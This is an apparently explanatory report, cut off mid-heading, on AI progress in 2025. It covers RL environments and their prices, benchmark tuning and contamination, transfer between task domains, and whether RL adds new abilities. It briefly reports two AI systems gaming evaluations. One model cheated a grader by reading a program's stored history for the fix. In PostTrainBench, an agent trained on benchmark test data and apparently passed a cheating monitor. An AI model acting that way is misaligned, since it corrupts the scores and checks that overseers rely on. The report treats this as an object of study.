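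Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure used an OpenAI number from August 2024, and the three companies' true revenue rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling that rate, the top of the growth range many respondents assumed, gives $19 billion, whereas the actual increase was almost fivefold. Respondents also gave ranges they thought were 80% likely to contain each result. Only 58% of these ranges contained the actual revenue figure, compared with 70% to 87% for the benchmarks. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, which is the opposite of the common belief that AI did well on tests but disappointed in the market.

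The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both rose. The median forecast was only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but that rating rose too. Many respondents had doubted that models could give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

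A more aggressive forecast fared worse. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the leading companies were at most two months apart. The group's best guess, with very wide uncertainty, was that no company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's.

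The 65% figure is imprecise, and the forecasters graded their own predictions. It averages over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75%, but nearly half of those concern computing power, which the group considers a less direct sign of progress. The grade for time horizons depends on which of the group's own forecasts one uses. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group had actually published, which contained an error.

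## How training aimed at a task family raises its scores

Forecasters in the AI 2025 survey expected very high scores on SWE-bench Verified because companies advertised their results on it, which gave them good reason to train for it. A company can do that without using the test's questions, by choosing a family of tasks, such as repairing software or filling in spreadsheets, and giving the model a lot of practice at them after pretraining. This targeted post-training can raise a benchmark score quickly, but the higher score doesn't show whether the model got better at anything else.

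### From a task family to a higher score

Once a company has chosen a task family, it needs tasks, a place for the model to attempt them and a way to grade the attempts. A reinforcement learning (RL) environment combines all three. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, describe one example, a copy of Airbnb in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. The environment determines which actions the model can take, such as clicking or typing, and what each action does. A grader, usually a program, then checks the answer.

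Companies can produce coding tasks in bulk from the history of existing software. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, explain the process using the public project SWE-rebench. It starts with about 450,000 changes that programmers proposed to shared code. A language model works out how to install each program, and SWE-rebench runs the program's tests before and after the human fix. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails beforehand, every failing test passes afterwards and nothing else breaks. After all the filters, 21,336 tasks remain, less than 5% of the original changes. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks of this general kind to train its V3.2 model.

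Experts can also write solutions for the model to imitate through fine-tuning. Doctors, lawyers and finance professionals design tasks, write answers and set grading criteria. Barber and Denain report that fine-tuning is more practical where good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. Companies often combine fine-tuning with training against a grader by reusing a model's successful attempts as examples in later training.

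In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), each of the model's many attempts at a task earns a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training then changes the model's adjustable numbers, w, to increase

J(w) = the average of r(x, y) over training tasks x and the attempts y that the model makes at them.

Because r is either 0 or 1, J is the model's success rate on its training tasks. Practical versions often add a penalty to keep the model close to its starting point.

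A common method called GRPO decides what to reinforce by comparing attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, attempt i gets the weight

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

where r̄ is the average reward for that task. If 16 of 64 attempts succeed, r̄ is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The update makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed attempts less likely. If all 64 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing.

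This kind of practice therefore works only on tasks the model can already do occasionally. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, compared with 6% for a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached about 70%. The AI researcher Millidge thinks reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to get some reward at the start (*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, 2025).

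Finally, the company tests the model on separate tasks. For bug fixing it might use SWE-bench Verified, whose problems have the same form as those in SWE-rebench. By then the model may have practised on tens of thousands of similar problems without seeing any from the test. J measures only success on the training tasks, so any improvement on other tasks is a side effect. The size of that side effect was one of the main points of disagreement in 2025.

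### Why mathematics and programming came first

Mathematics needs almost no environment, because a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one. Software often comes with tests already written. Companies therefore had plenty of tasks in both fields that they could grade automatically, millions of times. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, o1 improved most in fields like these, and reasoning models were difficult to improve where success was harder to define.

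Even a clear check can reward the wrong behaviour. Barber and Denain describe a case in which a model found the human fix by looking ahead in a program's stored history. If the grader accepts that answer, training makes the model more likely to cheat next time. Interviewees consistently ranked resistance to such cheating as the most important quality of a good environment, and one said that achieving it took many rounds of revision. Tests also miss differences in quality, since two fixes can both pass even if one makes the program much harder to maintain.

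Companies then moved on to office work that they could find ways to check, such as filing an expense report, building a pivot table or updating customer records. One interviewee thought demand for mathematics tasks might already be shrinking. The order in which models improved in 2025 therefore partly reflects how easy the work was to check. Rapid gains in mathematics are weak evidence of similar gains on tasks that are no harder for people but much harder to grade.

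### What companies paid for practice

Companies rarely publish what they pay, so the best price information comes from interviews and industry analysts. Barber and Denain's interviewees supplied most of the figures below, and SemiAnalysis supplied the price of a simple copy of a website.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
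| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with an environment company | often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive use of an environment or task | 4 to 5 times the shared price |

Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies for ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users. At $20,000 each, each hundred copies would cost $2 million, a small sum for OpenAI. In September 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The report doesn't establish how much Anthropic eventually spent.

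At an average of $1,000 each, a million tasks would cost $1 billion. The computation needed to practise on them could cost even more. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per task in one training run. Using each task in five runs brings the total to $2,400, or $2.4 billion for a million tasks. Mechanize sells such tasks and uses the calculation to argue that developers should pay for good ones. A developer that runs its own chips may pay less than the assumed price per token.

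Environments still cost much less than computation overall. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

The revenues of data companies give another rough idea of scale. Kourabi and Patel put Scale AI's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion and believe its competitor Surge was earning close to $1 billion a year. Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade training tasks, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier. About 91% of it came from developers of foundation models, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and reported in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

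These totals include ordinary labelling and evaluation, so they overstate spending on practice tasks. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. That estimate has the same problem, and Forbes's sources gave no separate figure for environments.

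Chinese developers also buy recordings of people at work. 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a record of a user's behaviour, and about 10,000 yuan for one that includes every step of a work task. Buyers had started training models with and without purchased data to see whether it helped, and they blacklisted suppliers whose data was poor.

OpenAI's models are the best example of what post-training could achieve. Kourabi and Patel write that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so its gains over 18 months came from post-training alone. GPT-4o's early 2025 version scored about 130 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-5 scored 150. If Kourabi and Patel are right, the whole gain of about 20 points came from better post-training and the longer reasoning it made possible.

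Google reached the frontier with much less reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel estimate that it used less than 5% as much computation for post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as for pretraining it. They think the share was still comparatively small for Gemini 3, whose Pro version led the Epoch index in November 2025. Buying practice tasks was therefore not the only way to improve a model in 2025, although Google may also have chosen its pretraining data to suit particular tasks.

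### Four reasons a score can rise

A model may score higher because its general ability has improved, which helps with many kinds of task, or because it has gained real skill in only one task family. Scores can also rise through contamination, where test questions or close copies of them end up in the training data. Or a developer may have tuned the model to a benchmark's particular questions and format, which raises its score without adding much of the underlying skill. The table shows the effect each cause would have alone.

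| Cause | Leaked test questions | New questions in the same format | Same skill, different format | Other task families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | better | no change | no change | no change |
| Tuning to a benchmark | better | better | little change | little change |
| Skill in one task family | better | better | better | little change |
| General ability | better | better | better | better |

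SWE-bench shows how contamination and benchmark tuning can arise. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that many task descriptions in the original benchmark allowed several valid fixes, but the tests accepted only one. A model can pass such a problem by luck, by having seen the answer, or by having learned what this benchmark's tests tend to accept. To avoid such faults, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 problems and kept 500 for the Verified version. But 虎嗅 reports that a later check of 138 of those problems found substantial faults in 59.4%. It also relays unconfirmed reports that some developers buy questions to climb leaderboards.

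In *AI in 2025*, Leech divides the year's apparent progress among the same four causes. He calls tuning to a benchmark "benchmaxxing" and training for skill at a narrow set of tasks "usemaxxing". He thinks it reasonable to give each cause a quarter of the total, "with low confidence". An even split is what one would guess with little idea of the real proportions. Taken literally, it means that half the progress was real and half of the real progress was narrow.

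The four shares in this guess matter for acceleration only if they changed over time, because constant shares cancel out when we compare one year's pace with another's. The frontier on the Epoch index rose about 6 points a year at the older pace and 12.4 points in 2025. Suppose that general ability accounted for half of the older gains and a quarter of the newer ones. It would then have contributed about 3 points a year in both periods, and the whole acceleration would have come from the other three causes. Nobody has measured the shares well enough to confirm or rule out such a shift.

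### Giving old and new models the same practice

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) separated the effect of task practice from other improvements in models released up to 2024. It divided 56 pretrained models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those trained before and after November 2023, because developers' reports from about that time began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. The researchers treat these practices as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and distinguish them from leaking test questions.

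They tested the models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and on the school word problems of GSM8K. To compare models of different sizes fairly, they fitted

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + δN.

Here r is the score from guessing, C is pretraining computation, and c is the point where the model starts to beat guessing. α is the gain from further computation. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so δ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

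The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K they used about 600,000 mathematics examples. Older models gained far more than newer ones, whose lead fell to about half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. Models with more pretraining still did better, so the practice had not pushed every model to the maximum score.

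Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of the older models on the practice data. The copies gained 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When the copies and the originals then received the same further practice, the difference between them almost disappeared again. Task practice can therefore produce the whole lead, which makes it a likely explanation even though developers rarely publish their training data.

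Changing the format of two other tests helped to rule out contamination. ARC contains school science questions, and HellaSwag involves choosing the sentence that sensibly continues a passage. Testers normally score both by the probability the model assigns to each full answer, and newer models had no significant lead when scored this way. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Scoring MMLU by the probability of each full answer almost eliminated their lead on that test. The lead came mostly from being better at answering multiple-choice questions, and not necessarily from greater knowledge.

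This is strong evidence that training for specific tasks can look like general progress. After the adjustment, the best score achievable with a given amount of computation improved about a sixth as much as it had first appeared to. But the comparison holds computation constant, so it is consistent with models improving as companies used more of it. Some efficiency gains also remained after the adjustment. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B after similar amounts of pretraining computation, and it is much cheaper to run because it has about a ninth as many parameters.

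The researchers found similar results on five more benchmarks and with 36 chat models. These results don't cover the reasoning models of 2025. Giving those models equal practice before comparing them would also be a good test, but outsiders cannot freely retrain the leading companies' models.

### When a specialist beats the official model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) shows how little compute a narrow gain can take. The experiment had AI agents post-train four small pretrained models. In each run, an agent had one model, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 chip. It had to find its own data and choose its own method. The rules banned training on the test questions and submitting a different model. A language model checked for cheating, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

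The AI agent GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of function calling, which means turning a request into a correctly formed command for another program. Google's official post-trained version scored 67%, but Google had built a general assistant, while the agent trained the model only for function calling.

The agents did much worse overall. The next table compares the untrained models, the models trained by the best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) and the developers' official versions. The figures are percentages, averaged over the four small models.

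| Benchmark | Untrained | Best agent | Official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
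| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent's 23.2% comes from separate models, each trained for one benchmark, whereas each official model had to handle all seven. Training for a single target therefore doesn't guarantee success. It worked for function calling, which has a fixed format and an exact check, but failed badly for creative writing. In the later conference version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent's average rose to 27.9%, still far below the official models' 51.1%.

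Much of the average gain also came from learning how to answer. Untrained models scored below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA because their answers often had the wrong form. Rank and colleagues raised the untrained average from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training, by adding worked examples to the prompt and changing its format. That is about two thirds of the best agent's gain. But prompting raised the function calling score only from 1.5% to 1.7%, so nearly all of the improvement on that task came from training.

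The 89% result calls for some caution because Codex Max repeatedly trained on this benchmark's test data. The published dataset has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and the agent used it with three of the four small models. The reported run apparently passed the cheating check, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the check can miss violations. A fluke is less likely because an agent also trained another small model, SmolLM3-3B, to 91% on the same test, while the official version, which its developer had specifically trained to use tools, scored 84%.

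Rank and colleagues tested each specialized model only on its target benchmark. They describe a model tuned only for function calling as less general, but their experiment doesn't show how much worse it became at other tasks.

### How four benchmarks can raise the average of ten

Suppose researchers follow ten benchmarks and a company trains its model for four of them. Scores on those four rise by 20 points each, and scores on the other six rise by 1 point each. The mean gain is (4 × 20 + 6 × 1)/10 = 8.6 points, but the median gain is 1. Someone who sees only the mean would conclude that models had improved substantially on all the benchmarks.

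The same arithmetic can make the mean score accelerate. If the company had trained for only two benchmarks the year before, the mean would have risen by 4.8 points that year. Training for four instead of two nearly doubles the pace, even though practice is no more effective and the untrained skills still improve by 1 point a year. The gain is a one-off jump, because the mean's growth falls back to 1 point a year once the company stops adding task families.

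The median would catch this within a single year, but it can mislead over a longer period. In the next table, the company trains for four different benchmarks in the second year.

| Benchmarks | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Gain over both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Next four | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Last two | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean | 8.6 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 21 |

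Progress is narrow in each year and broad over the two years together. The model became much better at eight kinds of task, but it learned them separately, and it hardly improved at the two it wasn't trained for.

### Skills bought one at a time

Millidge and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think that much of the frontier's progress happened in roughly this way. Millidge thinks that better data explain most of the progress that extra computation cannot, though people usually credit it to better algorithms. He thinks the data are better largely because they are closer to the tasks people measure. The Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but scores far higher, although Llama 2 would probably do better on questions nobody tests, such as those about obscure forum posts from 2008. He compares the models to two children of equal aptitude, one drilled from birth for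 an exam and the other raised in the jungle.

He also compares this training to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which companies paid specialists to turn their reasoning into rules. Companies now pay specialists for worked examples. He argues that if a model needs so much help with each skill, it still lacks the ability to learn that AGI would require, and this made him expect AGI slightly later.

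Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence and that his case is "theoretically just vibes", but the equal-practice experiment supports part of it. Before the extra training, the Qwen 1.5 models clearly beat Llama 2 and the older Pythia family. Afterwards, all three followed similar trends.

Millidge also proposed a direct test: training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of computation. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports a similar experiment, with designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and datasets from 2019 to 2025. The result could suggest that better data accounts for most of the progress of the pretraining era, though the article calls that interpretation naive. The experiment also covers only pretraining, and better data is not necessarily narrower, since training on a well-filtered copy of the web can improve many skills at once.

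Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, bases an argument on companies' spending to have models practice with web browsers and Excel. Companies would have little reason to pay for this if models could soon learn on the job as people do, without first rehearsing every program they might use. If models won't be able to do that soon, he argues, AGI is not close. His example is a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares slides differently and each job contains many such small tasks, so separate training for every one would rarely be worth building.

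Patel considers two objections. The first is that companies need this laborious training only until they have an automated AI researcher, which will then invent a better way to learn. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve that problem, and he points out that an AI researcher doesn't need to be taught how to make PowerPoint slides. The second objection is that teaching a model a skill once and then copying the model is more efficient than having each copy learn the skill separately. He accepts this for common tools but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company.

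The second objection seems stronger than Patel allows. A company can spread the cost of a $300,000 copy of Slack over millions of users, which no employer can do when training a person. Buying skills one at a time could therefore make sense even for a company that expects its models to learn on the job soon. The spending is therefore only modest evidence about what companies believe.

Andrew Ng, who teaches machine learning, agrees with much of the diagnosis but not with the gloomier conclusion. His *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* describes how developers laboriously assemble data for each subject and build practice environments for each kind of action. He rejects the idea that models will reach AGI within a few years, but he expects these piecemeal improvements, along with the limited generalisation that models do achieve, to keep driving rapid progress. A customer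 who needs spreadsheets filled in benefits just as much if the model had to be trained on spreadsheets specifically.

A reader who replied to Patel's post argued that practice in enough varied environments might produce an agent that can work out unfamiliar situations, much as pretraining on enough varied text gave models common-sense knowledge that nobody taught them item by item. Even if it didn't, the reader wrote, a large group of AI agents could identify the skills they lacked, build environments for practising them and train their successors. Each skill might take a thousand times as much experience as a person needs, but thousands of copies could collect it at once. The reader conceded that this wouldn't work for skills such as winning a war, which nobody can practise a thousand times.

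Patel's argument is mainly about how close AGI is, and it is compatible with fast or even accelerating progress before then. Companies can accelerate piecemeal progress by buying more skills each year, as in the invented example, for as long as their budgets grow and people can still write good tasks. If progress came from general ability instead, each new task family should need less practice than the last. Developers could check this in their own training records, but the prices and revenues that outsiders can see don't show how much practice each new skill required.

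## Whether training on checkable tasks carries over to others

On both the narrow and the broad reading of 2025, models became much better at the mathematics and programming they were trained on. The readings differ on how much that training improved everything else, an effect researchers call transfer. Outsiders can't measure transfer in the leading companies' training runs, but they can train a small, publicly available model on one kind of task and test it on others.

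A simple measure is the transfer ratio,

T = average gain on untrained tasks / average gain on trained tasks.

In the earlier example of ten benchmarks, scores rose 20 points on each of the four targeted by training and 1 point on each of the other six, so T was 0.05. If T had been 0.5, the average gain across all ten would have been 14 points instead of 8.6. A negative T means training made the model worse at other tasks.

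### What mathematics practice does to other skills

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on mathematics alone. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning (RL) and the others by fine-tuning on correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. They then tested the copies on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as science questions and programming, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions.

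The average mathematics score of the copy trained with reinforcement learning rose from 27.7% to 53.8%. This copy also gained 20.8 points on other reasoning tasks and 7.6 points on tasks that need little reasoning. A copy fine-tuned on long worked solutions gained almost as much in mathematics but lost 24.5 points on tasks that need little reasoning.

The likely reason is that RL reinforces answers the model wrote itself, while fine-tuning makes it write more like another model. When asked for a resignation email, the fine-tuned copy used words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which belong in a long mathematical argument. In that example, 158 of its tokens ranked differently in the original model's predictions, compared with 14 for the RL copy.

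About two thirds of the gain on other reasoning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Both fine-tuned copies scored almost 70% on that test, so the original model had probably failed mostly because it didn't answer in the expected form. Without that test, T for other reasoning falls from 0.80 to 0.36.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found much less transfer. They compared 18 open models before and after RL and found that scores rose by an average of 2.9 points on tasks like those in training and fell by an average of 3.2 points on others. Results varied widely between models. Eight of the 18 got worse even at the kind of task they were trained on. One coding model with 7 billion parameters lost 23 points on other tasks, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family gained 24.

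Their own runs are easier to interpret because each model was trained on only one kind of task. The table compares their mathematics runs with those of Huan and colleagues.

| Training on mathematics | Untrained tasks | Gain on trained tasks | Gain on untrained tasks | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, Qwen3-14B-Base (Huan and colleagues) | Other reasoning | 26.2 | 20.8 | 0.80 |
| RL, Qwen3-14B-Base (Huan and colleagues) | Little reasoning | 26.2 | 7.6 | 0.29 |
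| Fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B-Base (Huan and colleagues) | Little reasoning | 22.1 | −24.5 | −1.11 |
| RL, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (Hu and colleagues) | Code and specialist knowledge | 6.5 | 1.4 | 0.22 |
| RL, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (Hu and colleagues) | Code and specialist knowledge | 3.1 | −1.8 | −0.58 |

Much of the difference probably comes from the starting models. Huan and colleagues began with a model fresh from pretraining, which had not yet learned to answer questions properly, so almost any practice could raise many of its scores. Hu and colleagues chose models that could already follow instructions. A company that adds mathematics practice to an existing assistant is closer to the second case. But Hu and colleagues' models were also tiny, and when the gain on trained tasks is only 3 points, a small error changes the ratio a lot.

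Hu and colleagues found that models trained on mathematics, code or both improved on average by 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 points on medical, legal, financial and similar questions. As training in mathematics went on, the gap between trained and untrained tasks widened and then levelled off.

### Skills that need their own practice

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) took two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy of each for each of six domains, using 3,000 examples per domain. Training on any of the domains improved performance in mathematics, code and science. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" (working out what a program does without running it) improved mainly when the model was trained on that same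 domain.

The researchers attribute this to the large amount of mathematics, code and science in pretraining text, which means practice on almost anything can bring those skills out. They say the model still has to learn less familiar skills. Practice in other domains readily improved scores on easy mathematics and coding tests, but it helped much less on hard ones such as the AIME contest.

The starkest example is zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained with a focus on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 34.9% for Cheng and colleagues' model of the same size, which was trained on all six domains. On zebra puzzles, the mathematics model scored 0.5% and the mixed model 45.2%, so what the first model learned from mathematics was almost no help with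 these puzzles.

A model trained on all six domains usually matched or beat the specialists on their own tests. A company can therefore teach many skills in one run, which would make progress look broad even if little transferred between them. Choosing harder mathematics problems for training raised the AIME score by 5.9 points but lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, by 9.2 points.

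Experiments in 2026 mostly confirmed that training on one kind of task helps with others, but only partly and unevenly. For models trained in one domain and tested in another, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated guaranteed minimum accuracies, which are more cautious than ordinary test scores. Nine of the twelve pairings improved on the original model. Training on mathematics helped in every other domain, but training on writing database queries lowered the guaranteed minimum for mathematics by 4 points.

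Agents show a similar pattern. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained models in one environment and tested them in others. The models gained an average of 3.3 to 3.4 points in unfamiliar environments, far less than in the one where they had trained, and sometimes got worse. *Gym-V* (2026), which used visual tasks, found that training on a broad range of tasks transferred better than training on a narrow range, and that training on one multi-turn game seldom helped with another. This matters for 2025 because companies were then moving from single questions to long tasks done by agents.

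### New abilities or better use of old ones

Transfer between domains is one test of how much RL improves a model's underlying abilities. Another is whether the trained model can solve problems that the original model couldn't solve at all. According to the elicitation view, it mostly can't, because RL makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

The main evidence comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

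1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The original model solves A in 10% of attempts and B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 60% of attempts and never solves B.

| | First problem, one attempt | Second problem, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is five times as good on the first attempt but solves fewer problems overall. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better when allowed only a few attempts, but the original models caught up and overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher than the trained one at 128 attempts. Results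 were similar for programming and for mathematics with pictures.

A model might guess the right number after enough attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning for the hardest school word problems that each model had solved. The original model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 it had solved. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program must pass every test.

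They found that distillation from a stronger model did raise pass@k across the whole range. They concluded that RL as practised then was limited by what the original model could already do.

### How the elicitation view fared in 2026

The crossover has held up, but the conclusion that RL adds nothing new has held up less well. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reproduced the crossover with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 500 mathematics problems, ordinary RL raised success at one attempt from 64.5% to 77.5% and lowered success within 256 attempts from 96.2% to 93.0%.

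In their explanation, the model makes eight attempts at each problem in a typical training run. If even one succeeds, the model's success rate is probably high enough that it would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. More practice on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it reduces the variety of the model's answers, so the model can miss rare solutions to other problems. A fall in pass@256 could therefore hide some real gains.

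Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's level on two difficult benchmarks. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30.

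A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256. Models may therefore have already had some of the apparently new abilities but succeeded very rarely, and the dispute is partly about how often a model must succeed to count as having an ability. For a user, a rise from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in two is as useful as a new ability.

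The result also depends on the task and the size of the model. On AIME, Cheng and colleagues found a crossover at 64 attempts for their smaller model but none for the larger one. On zebra puzzles, RL extended what both models could solve. Longer training may also help. Cheng and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project and the best-known argument for this, as showing that prolonged RL can find strategies that the original model misses even with extensive sampling.

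*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports both sides. It examined 29 school word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL but solved afterwards. The original model could solve every one when given up to 64 attempts at each, as the elicitation view predicts. But when the researchers continued another run for 2,000 steps after it seemed to have stopped improving, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, even when they ignored formatting mistakes.

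*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what RL changes in a model. RL raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, about nine tenths of the full gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright" alone raised the score to 13.2%.

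These results fit the elicitation view, since the original model wrote 96% of each answer. But it could not make the important choices by itself. Using its own most likely token at the same points gave only 14.7%, and a method that strengthens a model's existing preferences brought no consistent gain on these problems. RL had taught the model which tokens to choose at a few important points, rather than simply making it more confident.

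### Why reliability can transform long tasks

Even if RL only made models more reliable, it could greatly improve their performance on long tasks. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing the task correctly is pⁿ.

| Success at each step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Number of steps with a 50% chance of finishing |
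|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 95% to 99%, its score on a benchmark of single steps rises by 4 points, but the tasks it can finish half the time become about five times as long. METR's time horizons could therefore have grown quickly in 2025 even if models didn't learn to do any single step that they couldn't do before.

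The calculation is too simple in two ways. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so a 5% error rate at each step may be less damaging than the table suggests. Mistakes also tend to cluster. If an agent fails because it lacks a skill the task requires, raising its success rate at the other steps won't help.

The value of RL also depends on whether anyone can check the answers. With a reliable checker, a user could run the original model 256 times and keep an attempt that passed, which would reproduce much of the benefit of RL at a higher running cost. If there is no such checker, the user has no easy way to pick the right answer from the 256, so the model needs to be right on the first attempt.

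If the elicitation view is right, this kind of progress has a limit, because a model can't become more than fully reliable at what it can already do. RL would then give each pretrained model a boost that eventually ran out, which would look like a one-off jump unless better pretraining raised the limit. But the limit was not close in these experiments. Yue and colleagues found that the trained models' success rate on a single attempt was still more than 40 points below the original model's success rate within 256 attempts. In *AI in 2025*, Leech says of this "deflationary theory" of RL that even if it is right, "this isn't saying much".

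### The dispute over tasks without a checker

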